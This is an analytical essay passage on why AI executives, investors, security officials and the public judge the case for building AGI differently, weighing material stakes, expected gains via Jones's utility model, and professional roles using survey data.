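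Markets sometimes cancel out wishful thinking. Forsythe et al. (1999) studied election markets, where people trade contracts on who will win, and found signs that traders overrated the outcomes they preferred. In their laboratory markets, relative prices still stayed close to predictions on average, apparently because wishful thinking inflated all the prices in the same proportion. The stock market is unlikely to correct a bias about extinction, because a trader who bet on extinction could never collect. High AI share prices are therefore poor evidence that AGI is safe.

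### Same training, different employer

Outside the laboratory, researchers can't assign jobs at random, but they can compare people with similar training who work for different employers. In a Pew survey of AI experts by McClain and colleagues, 60 percent of those at universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those at private companies.

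That gap is too large to be chance, and it runs in the direction the material stakes explanation predicts. Company experts were also somewhat less likely to doubt the government's ability to regulate AI (48 percent versus 56), so a little of the gap may reflect a more trusting temperament. But the question was about companies' conduct, not how dangerous AI is. A researcher could trust her employer completely and still think AGI will probably kill her. People at companies also know things about their colleagues that outsiders don't, so some of their confidence may be deserved.

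University experts also have a stake, because they depend on grants and students, and both are easier to get when people are excited about AI. Comparing company experts with university experts therefore compares people with a large stake to people with a smaller one, which would understate any effect of stakes on belief. On the other hand, nearly four in ten company experts said they had little or no confidence in their own industry, so their financial stake evidently did not prevent them from doubting it.

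Older studies of other hazards measured beliefs about danger itself. A survey of US Society of Toxicology members, published by Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Paul Slovic in 1992, found that toxicologists who worked for industry thought chemicals more benign than those who worked for universities or the government did. *Evaluating chemical risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1997) found a similar split in Britain, where industrial toxicologists had more favourable attitudes to chemicals than academic ones. The British toxicologists also disagreed considerably about how toxic particular chemicals were after reading summaries of the same animal studies. When experts disagree this much about the same evidence, material stakes could easily influence their judgments.

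Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith found much the same with nuclear waste in 1993. They surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers and found that life scientists saw more risk than physicists, chemists and engineers. Whatever their field, scientists at universities and in state or local government also thought nuclear energy and its waste more dangerous than scientists who worked as business consultants, in private research laboratories or for federal organisations.

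The federal employees complicate that result. They held no shares in nuclear power, so if material stakes explain their views, the stake must have been a budget or a career. The federal government was also responsible for finding a site for the waste, and someone whose agency has promised to bury it safely has reasons to think this is possible, only some of them financial. Either material stakes or professional role could produce the pattern, and Barke and Jenkins-Smith's comparison cannot separate them.

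People also choose their employers. An optimist about chemicals may be happier at a chemical company, and a pessimist may prefer a university or never apply to industry. *Intuitive Toxicology II*, a Canadian repeat of the 1992 survey, gives this some support, since toxicologists' technical judgments varied with their sex and general outlook on the world as well as with their employer. An employer doesn't determine a toxicologist's sex and probably has little effect on how they feel about authority or equality.

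A little self-selection could produce Pew's result even if salaries changed nobody's opinion. Imagine 1,000 AI researchers who never change their minds, of whom 550 distrust AI companies, in line with the 55 percent in Pew's whole sample. Suppose that 16 percent of the distrustful researchers and 30 percent of the other 450 take jobs at companies, and everyone else goes to a university. The companies then employ 223 people, of whom 88 (39 percent) are distrustful, while the universities employ 777, of whom 462 (59 percent) are distrustful. That is almost exactly the gap that Pew found.

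Nobody can tell from a single survey which explanation is true. A researcher would have to question the same people before they took a job and again a few years later. An even better test would use a sudden change in the value of people's stakes. If stakes change beliefs and AI shares doubled in a month, employees who held a lot of them should become calmer than colleagues who held few, even though all of them had read the same news. People with a stake can still change their minds. In Just Capital's survey, the share of investors who expected AI to benefit society fell by 18 points between January and April 2026.

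### Are the warnings advertising?

Some critics think money has the opposite effect on what executives say. They argue that AI companies spread talk of extinction because it makes their products sound powerful or keeps regulators busy with distant dangers instead of present ones. Critics on the left popularized the charge, and the Republicans Ted Cruz and JD Vance have made versions of it.

The heads of the largest technology companies have mostly played down the dangers of AI, although companies with the most to sell ought to issue the most warnings if warnings were good advertising. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook answered "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon said in 2018 that the idea of an AI overlord was "overhyped". Satya Nadella of Microsoft told *WIRED* in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up".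 Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train large AI models and whose value rose about eightfold in the two years after ChatGPT came out. He compared AI to a microwave oven in a 2023 interview with the *New Yorker* and said he had never worried about it.

The warnings have mostly come from the heads of specialised AI companies, though there are exceptions. Elon Musk has warned of extinction for more than a decade, and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

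A defender of the charge could reply that those are the companies that need the advertising. Microsoft sells office software and wants its customers to feel safe, while a start-up seeking billions of dollars for a product it has not yet built must persuade investors that the product will be extraordinarily powerful. Sam Altman's public statements are a fair test of this. In February 2015, months before he and others founded OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In November 2023 he said that he did not think "we're all going to go extinct". In a September 2024 essay, the only downside he mentioned was upheaval in the job market.

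Altman's warnings were starkest when he had no AI company to promote, and he softened them while OpenAI still needed enormous sums. This fits poorly with the idea that he warned people to raise money. It does fit the explanation that material stakes changed his beliefs, with his fear fading as his company grew. It would also fit if he had learned to say what lawyers and politicians wanted to hear, or if he was sincerely reassured by chatbots that mostly followed instructions. None of these explanations accounts well for 2026, when Altman was again talking about slowing down, as were others inside the AI laboratories, even though far more money was at stake than before.

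The claim that AI companies talk about catastrophe to get rules that would hobble smaller rivals holds up a little better. In 2024, however, Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed Senate Bill 1047, a California bill that would have imposed binding safety rules on the most powerful AI models. This seems to count against the claim, since companies seeking such rules would have had reason to support the bill. But a company could still want people to worry about catastrophe in general while opposing each actual law.

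An executive can also sincerely warn about AGI and still profit, because an investor who is persuaded of its power but not its danger may well send money. The critics are right that warnings can attract investment, but they wrongly assume that someone must have planned it.

### People who see the danger and build anyway

If having a material stake in AGI lowered everyone's estimate of the danger, the people building it should be among the least worried. Huang and Nadella fit that pattern, but Musk founded an AI company, xAI, after years of warning about extinction. In 2015 Altman said that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". Evan Hubinger was working at Anthropic when he put the danger at more than 10 percent.

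The lawsuit experiments may explain the difference. Musk and Altman had formed their views of the danger before they had AI companies to protect, like the participants who read the case before they knew which side they were on. Nadella and Huang were already running large companies when the question became pressing. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a few famous men, and self-selection could also explain the difference. Someone who thinks AGI will decide the fate of humanity has more reason to start a company to build it than someone who expects a better search engine.

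A high estimate of danger can still be biased. If a stake in AGI halves his odds, as before, a founder who would have said 30 percent with nothing to gain says 18 percent. Most people would find that number shocking and take it as proof of his honesty. Nobody can observe the estimate he would have given without that stake, so the existence of worried builders does not refute the material stakes explanation. It does show that lower estimates of danger cannot be the whole reason people try to build AGI.

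Stakes may instead change what people do without changing their estimates. Maya Bar-Hillel and David Budescu argued in 1995 that many early experiments on wishful thinking really showed wishful betting. People gambled more on the outcomes they wanted, but there was no good evidence that they thought those outcomes were more likely. An investor who did the same with AGI would be a gambler, with a larger *G* in the earlier inequality but the same *p*.

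The wish to build might also distort a founder's estimate of what rivals will do. In the earlier example of the racer, building first made sense once the chance that a less careful rival would go ahead exceeded about 37 percent. Suppose a founder would put that chance at 30 percent if he had no stake in the answer. He should then hold back. If his stake raises his estimate to 40 percent, he goes ahead, even though he fears AGI no less than before. The students in the lawsuit experiments saw bias in their opponents but not in themselves, which suggests he could easily make this mistake. A survey that measured only AI executives' probability of catastrophe would miss it. Researchers would also have to ask executives how likely their rivals are to go ahead and how careless those rivals would be, then compare the answers with those of equally well-informed people who own no shares.

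## Are publics too far from the prize to see one?

A venture capitalist and a bus driver could agree about how dangerous AGI is and still disagree about whether anyone should build it. Suppose both think it has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. The venture capitalist expects success to make her one of the most influential people alive, while the bus driver expects it to put him out of work. She can want AGI built and he can want it stopped without either of them misreading the evidence, through motivated reasoning or otherwise. According to the distance explanation, elites and publics both understand the danger, and they disagree mostly because only elites have much to gain.

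This is a claim about payoffs. Pressing ahead looks good to a person when

*s* × *G* > Δ*p* × *L*.

Here *G* is the total gain from AGI, *s* is the share the person expects, *L* is what they would lose in a catastrophe, and Δ*p* is how much pressing ahead adds to the chance of one. The expected gain, *s* × *G*, already allows for the possibility that the gain never arrives. If *L* is 1, a person who expects a gain of 0.2 will accept up to 20 percentage points of added risk, and a person who expects 0.01 will accept only 1 point. If both believe that pressing ahead adds 5 points, only the first will want to do it.

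The share *s* applies only to the gain, because a company can keep its profits for shareholders or sell a treatment only to people who can afford it, while extinction would kill everyone. Ordinary citizens therefore bear the full risk in return for whatever fraction of the gain reaches them.

### "Build it first" is not a choice most people have

Publics are also distant from the prize because they cannot build AGI. Karnofsky's imagined friend responds to a warning by rushing to help the right people build AGI first, which takes money, expertise or political office. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, has none of these. His main worry about AI is that it will take jobs, including his own. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it", he said in the Los Angeles Times report on the AP-NORC poll.

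When McClain and colleagues asked people how much control they had over the use of AI in their own lives, 59 percent of adults and 46 percent of experts answered little or none. Experts at companies felt no more in control than experts at universities. Working at a company doesn't necessarily give an expert a say over AGI, since someone who writes software for reading X-rays has none. The people who have a say are too few to show up in a survey of a thousand experts.

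Being able to build AGI changes Δ*p*, even for someone with the same beliefs as everyone else. Suppose everybody agrees that AGI would carry a 10 percent risk of catastrophe whoever built it, and that if any one lab stopped, there would be a 90 percent chance of another lab building it anyway. A citizen who tells a pollster whether AI should go faster or slower is judging the whole enterprise, which adds 10 points of risk. The head of a lab is judging only his own part in it. If he stops, the risk falls from 10 percent to 9, so going ahead adds 1 point. An expected gain of 0.02 is enough to justify 1 point of risk but far too small to justify 10. The two could therefore give opposite answers even if they agreed about the danger, the rivals and how much they personally stood to gain.

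If the head of the lab also thinks his rivals are careless, as the racer does, his Δ*p* can be negative. Suppose their AGI would carry a 12 percent risk. If he stopped, the world would still face a 10.8 percent risk (90 percent of 12), which is more than the 10 percent risk from building AGI himself. He should then build it even if he expects to gain nothing from it.

President Trump stated the belief most plainly when he said that China will have the technology if America doesn't. Sam Altman may have held a version of it when he made his 2015 prediction about the end of the world. *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that he immediately added that he had just funded a company to do "AI safety research", which the article identifies as OpenAI. Someone who expects AI to end the world whatever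 he does will think that his own company adds little to the danger, and may hope that it reduces it. But this is a guess, because Altman did not give rivals as his reason.

Every lab can use this reasoning at once. If ten labs are each sure that the other nine will carry on, each can truthfully say that it adds almost nothing to the risk, even though together they add all 10 points. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, complained to the poll's reporters about the argument that "they're doing it, so we have to do it". She was talking about China, and she was judging the total risk. A lab head might answer that he doesn't control the total, but besides building or stopping, he can press for limits that would bind his rivals as well as himself. Success would remove most of the 10 points rather than 1. His small Δ*p* is a good excuse for building only if he has reason to think that such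 limits can't be achieved.

Most citizens can join the race only through their country, and the importance they place on national leadership varies by party. In June 2026, 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats told the Pew Research Center that American leadership in AI was extremely or very important. Even this national prize looks remote to most people. The Pulse of NH reported that only 30 percent of Americans in the October ABC News poll saw a big chance of AI leading to American dominance in the technology. A country can also dominate an industry without workers in other fields, such as truck drivers, noticing any benefit.

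### Who expects to gain?

Experts are far more likely than other people to expect AI to benefit them personally. McClain and colleagues found that 76 percent of experts thought AI was more likely to benefit them than to harm them, compared with 24 percent of adults. Fifteen percent of experts expected harm, compared with 43 percent of adults, and another third of adults were unsure.

Those 43 percent expect to lose from AI even if nothing catastrophic happens, which is worse than being far from the prize. Their *s* is negative, so no added risk is worth taking, however small. The unsure third might change their minds if someone showed them a benefit, but the people who expect harm would need compensation before they had any reason to start weighing the danger.

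Many people also think they know who will gain instead. In April 2026, 72 percent of the public told Just Capital that AI benefits shareholders, 42 percent that it benefits communities and 32 percent that it benefits workers. The poll left out uninterested adults, who might well be gloomier. Corporate leaders' plans suggest that the public is about right. When asked for their top three uses of the profits from AI, 72 percent of the leaders chose research and development and 54 percent chose returns to shareholders. The public most often chose reinvestment in the workforce and lower prices.

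Other pollsters have found the same suspicion. Groundwork Collaborative, a liberal group, and the polling firm Ipsos asked American workers who would benefit from AI in the workplace. More than half said only or mostly owners and executives, and 6 percent said workers, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Workers Say AI Will Make Jobs Harder*. In an Economist/YouGov poll from May, covered in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64 percent thought AI was unlikely to bring economic gains that benefit everyone.

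Hopes for AI also rise with income. Semafor's *AI exacerbates ‘class divide,’ progressive poll shows* reports from the Groundwork poll that four in ten people earning $100,000 or more expected AI to improve their jobs, compared with 19 percent of those earning under $50,000. The distance explanation would predict this difference, although a better job is a much smaller prize than a share in AGI.

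None of these polls can show that expecting little benefit from AI makes people want it slowed. Someone who already dislikes AI will probably tell a pollster that it won't do her any good. CBS News found that people who think AI will take jobs are also more pessimistic about it in other ways. Their fear about jobs may cause that pessimism, or they may be pessimistic about most things.

Americans are less gloomy about what AI will do to them than about what it will do to society, which counts against this explanation. If they disliked AI because they expected no share of the gain, they should be at least as gloomy about their own prospects. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 40 percent of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16 percent expected a positive one. For themselves personally, 31 percent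 expected a negative effect and 23 percent a positive one. In the ABC poll, 57 percent called AI bad for society, but 50 percent called it good for them, so at least 7 percent of Americans, and possibly many more, think AI is good for them and still bad for society.

But the benefit they have in mind is probably a chatbot that helps with letters and recipes. People can like that chatbot and still see nothing in AGI worth risking their lives for. A gain has to be very large to outweigh even a few percentage points of added risk, and The Pulse of NH reports that only 3 percent of Americans called AI "extremely good" for them, while 15 percent called it "extremely bad".

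### Why money makes a poor prize for the rich

An extra dollar matters less to someone who already has plenty, so the prospect of money should make publics more likely than elites to see AI as an opportunity, even though elites expect a lot of money from it and publics expect very little.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In one version of his model, a person's wellbeing, or utility, is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is their yearly spending as a multiple of the American average of about $40,000. Death counts as 0. An average American therefore has a utility of 6. (Jones chose the 7 to fit the usual estimate that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times what they spend in a year.) As spending rises, 1/*c* shrinks towards zero, so utility approaches 7 but never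 exceeds it. Even unlimited wealth would add only 1 to the average American's utility, while death would reduce it by 6.

Now offer her a gamble in which everyone dies with probability *δ* and otherwise she becomes infinitely rich. She should accept if

(1 − *δ*) × 7 > 7 − 1/*c*, or equivalently *δ* < 1/(7*c*).

With *c* = 1, she should accept a risk of up to 14 percent. Someone who spends ten times as much should accept at most 1.4 percent, and a tycoon who spends $40 million a year should reject any risk above 1 in 7,000.

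The same formula shows what a more modest gain is worth, such as an extra $4,000 a year to spend.

| Yearly spending | Highest acceptable risk for unlimited wealth | Highest acceptable risk for $4,000 more a year |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 29% | 6.3% |
| $40,000 | 14% | 1.5% |
| $400,000 | 1.4% | 0.01% |

An average American should accept slightly more risk to raise their spending by 10 percent than someone ten times as rich should accept to gain all the money in the world.

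These figures assume that nobody would get richer without AI. If ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would continue anyway, Jones calculates that the most an average person should risk for unlimited wealth falls from 14 percent to 7.1 percent. For growth of 10 percent a year, the most they should risk is 4.9 percent. Someone ten times as rich would still accept only about a tenth as much risk. Jones concludes that poor people should be more willing than rich people to gamble on AI.

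So if AGI were only a way to get richer, elites should be more cautious than the public. In the earlier inequality, with *L* set at 1, unlimited wealth is worth about 0.17 to an average American and 0.014 to someone ten times as rich. A venture capitalist who expects a gain of 0.2 must therefore have in mind something other than what she could buy.

The objection depends on utility levelling off. Economists sometimes use a logarithmic curve instead, on which utility keeps rising slowly without limit. With that curve, and a 1 percent risk of extinction for each year of 10 percent growth, Jones finds that people should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in spending. Wealth also matters much less. For a tenfold rise in spending, an average person should accept a 28 percent chance of extinction, and someone ten times as rich should accept 22 percent. But on a logarithmic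 curve, people offered infinite wealth should accept any risk short of certain death, which Jones finds unappealing. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches a similar result for a planner acting on behalf of humanity. If the risk of extinction cannot be removed, a planner with realistic risk aversion may prefer not to build AI that outperforms people at all economically valuable work. This result changes only if utility has no ceiling.

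Perhaps the curve differs from person to person. In the SIEPR article, Jones says that entrepreneurs who design AI may be more tolerant of risk than the average person, which is plausible because cautious people seldom found start-ups. If founders have something like the logarithmic curve and most citizens have the steeper one, founders will be more willing to gamble despite being richer. Temperament rather than distance from the prize would then explain the split. This would be a composition effect, like the one that arises because elites include more men.

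Money explains the public's side of the split much better. An average American who thought AGI added 5 points of risk would need her spending to rise by nearly half before the gamble was worth it. At 10 points, her spending would have to triple. Hardly anyone who thinks AI mainly benefits shareholders can expect gains that large, so her opposition makes sense even if she has no special fear of technology.

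A government could test whether distance from the prize matters by giving people a share of it. In a national survey by Just Capital, 65 percent of Americans said everyone should receive a direct financial benefit from the wealth that AI companies generate, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a public stake in the companies. Researchers could run a test without waiting for a law by describing AGI to two random halves of a sample and promising a yearly dividend from it to only one of them. If distance matters, the half promised a dividend should be more willing to press ahead, especially its poorer members, while giving the same probability of catastrophe as the other half. If its estimates of the danger were also lower, that would be evidence for the material stakes explanation.

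### Longer life, other people and power

Since money cannot explain why rich people would gamble, they must want something else, and Jones tests whether it could be longer life. He supposes that AI brings growth of 10 percent a year and also halves the death rate from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The acceptable risk of extinction rises from 4.9 percent with growth alone to 29 percent. For more risk-averse people, it rises from 1.9 percent to 26.5 percent. The increases are so large because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra money does.

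The effect is larger for the rich. For someone who spends ten times the average, Jones's formula gives an acceptable risk of 0.5 percent without the extra years and 25 percent with them. Longer life therefore answers the objection about wealth, because a billionaire who wants more time could rationally fund AGI despite a 10 percent chance that it kills him.

But an average citizen who expected the same extra years should accept even more risk, up to 29 percent. Longer life can explain the split only if elites expect to receive it and publics do not. Suppose a rich investor expects to live to 200, while an average citizen expects faster growth but no extra years. The investor should accept a risk of up to 25 percent and the citizen less than 5. If both put the risk at 10 percent, the investor will want AGI and the citizen will not, as the distance explanation requires.

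Publics may doubt that they would get the extra years themselves. CBS News found that most Americans think AI can lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs, but McClain and colleagues found a large gap between experts and the public on whether AI will be good for medical care. Someone could believe both that AI will cure cancer and that her insurer won't pay for the cure. Pollsters could test this by asking people whether they expect to get the cures themselves.

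Age provides a rough check. If longer life is the prize, older people should be readier to gamble, because they have fewer years to lose in a catastrophe and need a cure more urgently. Pew Research Center found that 28 percent of people aged 50 and over expected AI to affect them badly, compared with 37 percent of those under 30. But in 2024 young people were more favourable than older people, even though they had just as many years to lose. The reversal probably has more to do with entry-level jobs than with life expectancy.

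Many founders would say that they are building AGI to benefit humanity. In Jones's model, this does not by itself justify more risk, because each extra person who would gain from AGI is also an extra person it might kill. Concern for others changes the acceptable risk only if their circumstances differ from the founder's. A founder who spends $400,000 a year should accept a 1.4 percent risk of death in return for unlimited wealth for himself, but 29 percent on behalf of people who spend $20,000. The same reasoning may help explain why publics in some poorer countries are more optimistic about AI. In the United States, however, people on low incomes are among the least likely to think that AI will improve their jobs, so the founder would be risking their lives for a benefit that most of them don't expect.

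Concern for future generations can raise or lower the risk people would accept to build AGI. Jones finds that the earlier argument, that anyone who cares a great deal about future generations would refuse even a tiny risk, holds if AI only makes people richer. When he gives the future more weight, the acceptable risk for unlimited wealth falls from 7.1 percent to 3.1 percent. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30 percent to 91 percent, because future people would live longer too. Two altruists could therefore agree about the danger and the importance of future generations, yet reach opposite conclusions about building AGI because only one of them expects it to lengthen lives.

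Jones's model leaves out power and status, but they may fit the split between elites and publics best. Someone with $10 billion has little use for another billion, but may still badly want to be the person who built the most important machine in history. Power also can't be shared the way a cure can, because if everyone had equal power over AGI, nobody would be in charge. Publics are therefore far from this prize in both ways, since they can expect almost none of it and only those who can build AGI have a chance of winning it.

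The belief that others will build AGI anyway makes power even more important. If a founder is 90 percent sure that a rival would build it and cure the same diseases, building it himself adds only a tenth of the cures' expected value. But he would not get control, fame or the profits by waiting. Believing that AGI is coming regardless therefore removes most of a founder's humanitarian reason for building it, unless he thinks his rivals would be slower, more reckless or less willing to share.

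A hypothetical case could show which prize a founder wants. Suppose a public laboratory, just as fast as his own company and more careful, were about to build AGI and had promised to share the benefits with everyone. A founder who wanted the cures, for himself or for others, should be glad to close his company and wait, while one who wanted to be in charge would look for reasons to carry on.

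## Do professional roles turn threats into things to acquire?

A defence official who asks for a national AGI programme may simply be doing her job. She need not own AI shares or hope for fame or a longer life. According to the role explanation, people respond to a warning with whatever their post equips them to do, and they worry most about failures that others would blame on them. So two people with the same beliefs about AGI and the same share in its benefits could give opposite advice because one works for a defence ministry and the other for a public health agency.

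### Who gets the blame

Suppose the official reads that AGI could give whoever builds it first a decisive military advantage, and that it could also escape human control. If a rival country gets the advantage, she will have to explain to an inquiry why she let it happen, and she has a budget, contractors and purchasing rules she can use to prevent it. A loss of control would harm every country at once, and preventing it would take agreements with foreign governments that she has no authority to negotiate. She requests money to deal with the rival and assumes that someone else is dealing with the loss of control.

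*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 American national security professionals. In their written answers, many agreed that the government has no process for deciding how to respond to signs that control of an AI has been lost.

*Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968), the classic account of how officials' posts shape policy, questioned the assumption that a government chooses as a single rational person would. One of the political scientist Graham Allison's alternatives was that large organisations follow their existing routines, so leaders can order only what some department knows how to do. Another, bureaucratic politics, was that policy comes out of bargaining among officials who each see the problem from their own post, an idea usually summarised as "where you stand depends on where you sit". Allison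 later wrote with Morton Halperin that senior officials mainly care about the health of their organisation. According to E-International Relations, Allison and Halperin thought this depended on keeping influence, fulfilling missions and "securing the necessary capabilities". A warning about AGI gives a defence ministry grounds to ask for more influence, missions and capabilities.

A person's post helps to predict the position they will take, but not reliably. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the American military chiefs pressed for air strikes on the Soviet missiles, as their posts would suggest, but Robert McNamara, who ran the Defense Department, favoured a blockade. *Rethinking Allison's Models*, a critique from 1992, calls Allison's study of the crisis a landmark but concludes that all three of his models need substantial reformulation.

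An official who wants to build AGI may also see doing so as pure self-defence. In what international relations scholars call a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Those states respond with steps of their own, and everyone can end up in more danger. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is most severe when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

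AI seems to meet both conditions, at least in computer security. A system that finds software flaws can help its owner repair or exploit them. In the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 57 percent of the 42 people who answered the cybersecurity questions expected AI to help attackers more than defenders.

Officials must also guess how close the rival is. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that AGI might not arrive at a single moment outsiders can observe. An official who cannot tell whether China is close to building AGI will find it safer for her career to assume it is. Yet experts convened by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) cautioned against picturing a simple race, because China currently puts more weight on spreading AI through its existing industries. An American crash programme could persuade Beijing to start the race Washington feared.

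### An agency founded on a surprise

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is a good example of an institution that answers threats by building things. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, astonishing many Americans who had never imagined that the Soviets would reach space first. DARPA's *The Sputnik surprise* describes how this led the United States to create the agency on 7 February 1958.

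DARPA's original mission was to prevent technological surprise. *Strategic Vision*, an older DARPA page, explains that the mission later grew to include creating surprises for America's adversaries. The agency's current page, *Our Mission*, puts creation first in the stated aim, which is to "create and prevent technological surprise".

One mission led to the other because the surest way to avoid being surprised by an invention is to make it first, which surprises everyone else. A Soviet or Chinese official who studied DARPA's successes would have the same reason to found a similar agency, so the security dilemma applies here too.

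DARPA tries to prevent surprises mainly by searching the world for promising ideas and paying for projects that turn them into military capabilities, though a government could also spy on foreign laboratories or negotiate limits on what anyone builds. A DARPA manager who takes an AGI warning seriously will therefore probably start a project. The project need not be to build AGI, since the agency has also funded research on making the decisions of AI systems easier to understand, which many people who fear AGI would welcome.

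The Pentagon's leaders have been more explicit about hurrying. In an AI strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026, the department said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" for getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intended. If Hegseth's staff used the word that way, they had heard the warning about loss of control and decided to hurry anyway. But they may have meant only that the department's offices did not all need to agree first. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* summarises the sentence as preferring to move imperfectly over moving too slowly, which fits either reading.

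According to the same article, the budget did not follow. Routines can lead a ministry to seek to acquire something but also slow the purchase. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked what held back the military's use of AI, slow and outdated purchasing accounted for about a quarter of the answers. Some respondents also blamed a culture with almost no tolerance for a failed programme.

On his blog, Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky describes an attitude he thinks is widespread in government: "If AI is dangerous, we've gotta build it first". He finds officials, especially in national security, much less interested in dangers such as pandemics, which threaten their own country only because they threaten the whole world. He presents this as his own impression. He has spent years trying to interest people in those dangers, so he may best remember the officials who disappointed him.

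### Losses that investors do not bear

An investor's job is to estimate what a company might be worth. Limited liability lets her ignore much of the harm the company might do, because shareholders can lose no more than they put in.

Suppose a fund invests $10 million in an AI lab. The manager thinks the stake has a 10 percent chance of being worth $300 million and a 90 percent chance of being worth nothing. By her estimate, the fund's expected profit is 0.1 × $300 million − $10 million = $20 million.

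Then she reads an AGI warning and believes all of it. It convinces her that the technology is more powerful than she thought, so she raises the chance of success to 15 percent. She also now sees a 10 percent chance that the lab will go bankrupt after causing a disaster that kills a million people. That leaves a 75 percent chance of ordinary failure. Her expected profit is now 0.15 × $300 million − $10 million = $35 million. The warning has made the investment more attractive because it raised her estimate of the chance of success, and the fund would lose the same $10 million in a disaster as in an ordinary failure.

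The manager believes in the danger. She may even think, as a citizen, that the government should forbid what the lab is doing, which would fit the support for oversight that Just Capital found among investors. Her conclusion doesn't depend on a material stake of her own, because she would reach the same figures if she earned a fixed salary and owned no shares in the fund.

Limited liability protects her money, but it doesn't protect her life or the value of her investments in other companies. A pension fund that owns shares in nearly every large company would suffer badly from a disaster that wrecked the economy, while a venture capital fund that backs a few start-ups expects to write most of them off anyway. A bank that lends to an AI lab is in a different position from both, because it earns the same interest whether the lab merely succeeds or comes to dominate the world economy.

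If jobs shape how investors hear warnings about AGI, bankers and pension trustees should be more alarmed by them than venture capitalists who know just as much about AI. A difference between the groups would not prove that jobs cause it, because cautious people may choose to become bankers. But finding no difference would count strongly against the role explanation, at least for investors.

### What security professionals want

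The survey that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues carried out between April and July 2026 is the most direct test of Karnofsky's impression. The respondents included retired generals and former senior officials, and 87 percent had worked for the US government, typically for about ten years. When they weighed the speed of AI development against safety, 29 percent favoured speed, 32 percent favoured safety and 38 percent wanted a balance. Only 2 percent gave speed strong priority. Sixty-one percent wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements for AI-enabled weapons, while 10 percent opposed this.

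They still seem less cautious than the public. When Reuters/Ipsos asked Americans to choose between safety and staying ahead, 73 percent chose safety and only 4 percent did not pick a side. Among the professionals, 70 percent would have favored safety if everyone who wanted a balance had chosen it when pressed, and 51 percent if that group had split evenly. The comparison is rough because the two questions differ, but the gap is in the direction the role explanation predicts. Some of the gap may be demographic, since the professionals were probably older, better educated and more often male than the public, and such people tend to care more about American leadership in AI.

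The survey also asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by 2050, defined as more than 10 million deaths, and what is the highest risk of one that society should accept in exchange for the benefits of leading in AI. Of the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions, 45 percent put the risk above their own limit and 16 percent chose the same range for both.

A person who thinks the risk is already too high and still wants speed is probably a racer. The survey may not have found any, although 61 percent had reached their limit and only 32 percent favoured safety over speed. The first figure represents 34 of 56 people and the second about 36 of 111, so the 34 could all be among the 36. Other researchers could easily check, since the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the press release for the survey, invites them to analyse the data.

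These professionals mostly want to acquire AI systems other than AGI. When asked which kind of system they would prioritize, only 10 percent chose one that was both general-purpose and highly autonomous, the option closest to AGI. Another 28 percent chose general-purpose systems with little autonomy, and 28 percent chose autonomous systems with a narrow purpose. The respondents saw the best opportunities in cyber defence and intelligence analysis. An official who reads about AGI and then buys software that detects hackers has turned a threat into a purchase. She hasn't joined a race to build AGI, although her money may go to a company that has.

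The respondents' fears also match their jobs. Seventy-two percent ranked misuse by adversaries among the three greatest threats from AI to national security, while 39 percent included people gradually handing control to AI systems. One respondent complained that the security world sees AI as "a tool to acquire" when it is changing the conditions in which every country operates. Yet the respondents were aware of the warnings about loss of control, and their median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33 percent.

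The survey probably makes the security world look more cautious than it is. The institute invited 350 people through professional networks and personal recommendations, and those who worried about AI were more likely to take part. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, funded the work. Of the respondents, 85 percent dealt with AI's risks and opportunities in their jobs. Worrying about AI was part of the role for many of them, so their caution does not refute the role explanation.

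They also answered anonymously. The Institute for Security and Technology observes that strong private agreement on mandatory regulation has not led to broad public calls for it. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, and Philip Reiner, who runs the institute, write in their foreword to the survey that its most important finding is the gap between what respondents have concluded and what their institutions do. If Allison is right, we should expect such a gap. An official's job may change only what she recommends in a meeting and not her private opinion, in which case a defence ministry could race towards AGI even if most of its staff would rather not.

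Military officers also sometimes support adopting AI-enhanced military technology without trusting it. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports this from an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, who are among the most likely to become generals and admirals. The survey was about warfare rather than AGI, but an officer who wants a machine he distrusts, perhaps because the enemy will have one, is reasoning like people racing to build AGI.

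People with no security role also reason this way. In the spring of 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults about AI-enabled weapons. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that 39 percent supported developing them and 48 percent were opposed, but support rose 14 points, to 53 percent, if another country was building them.

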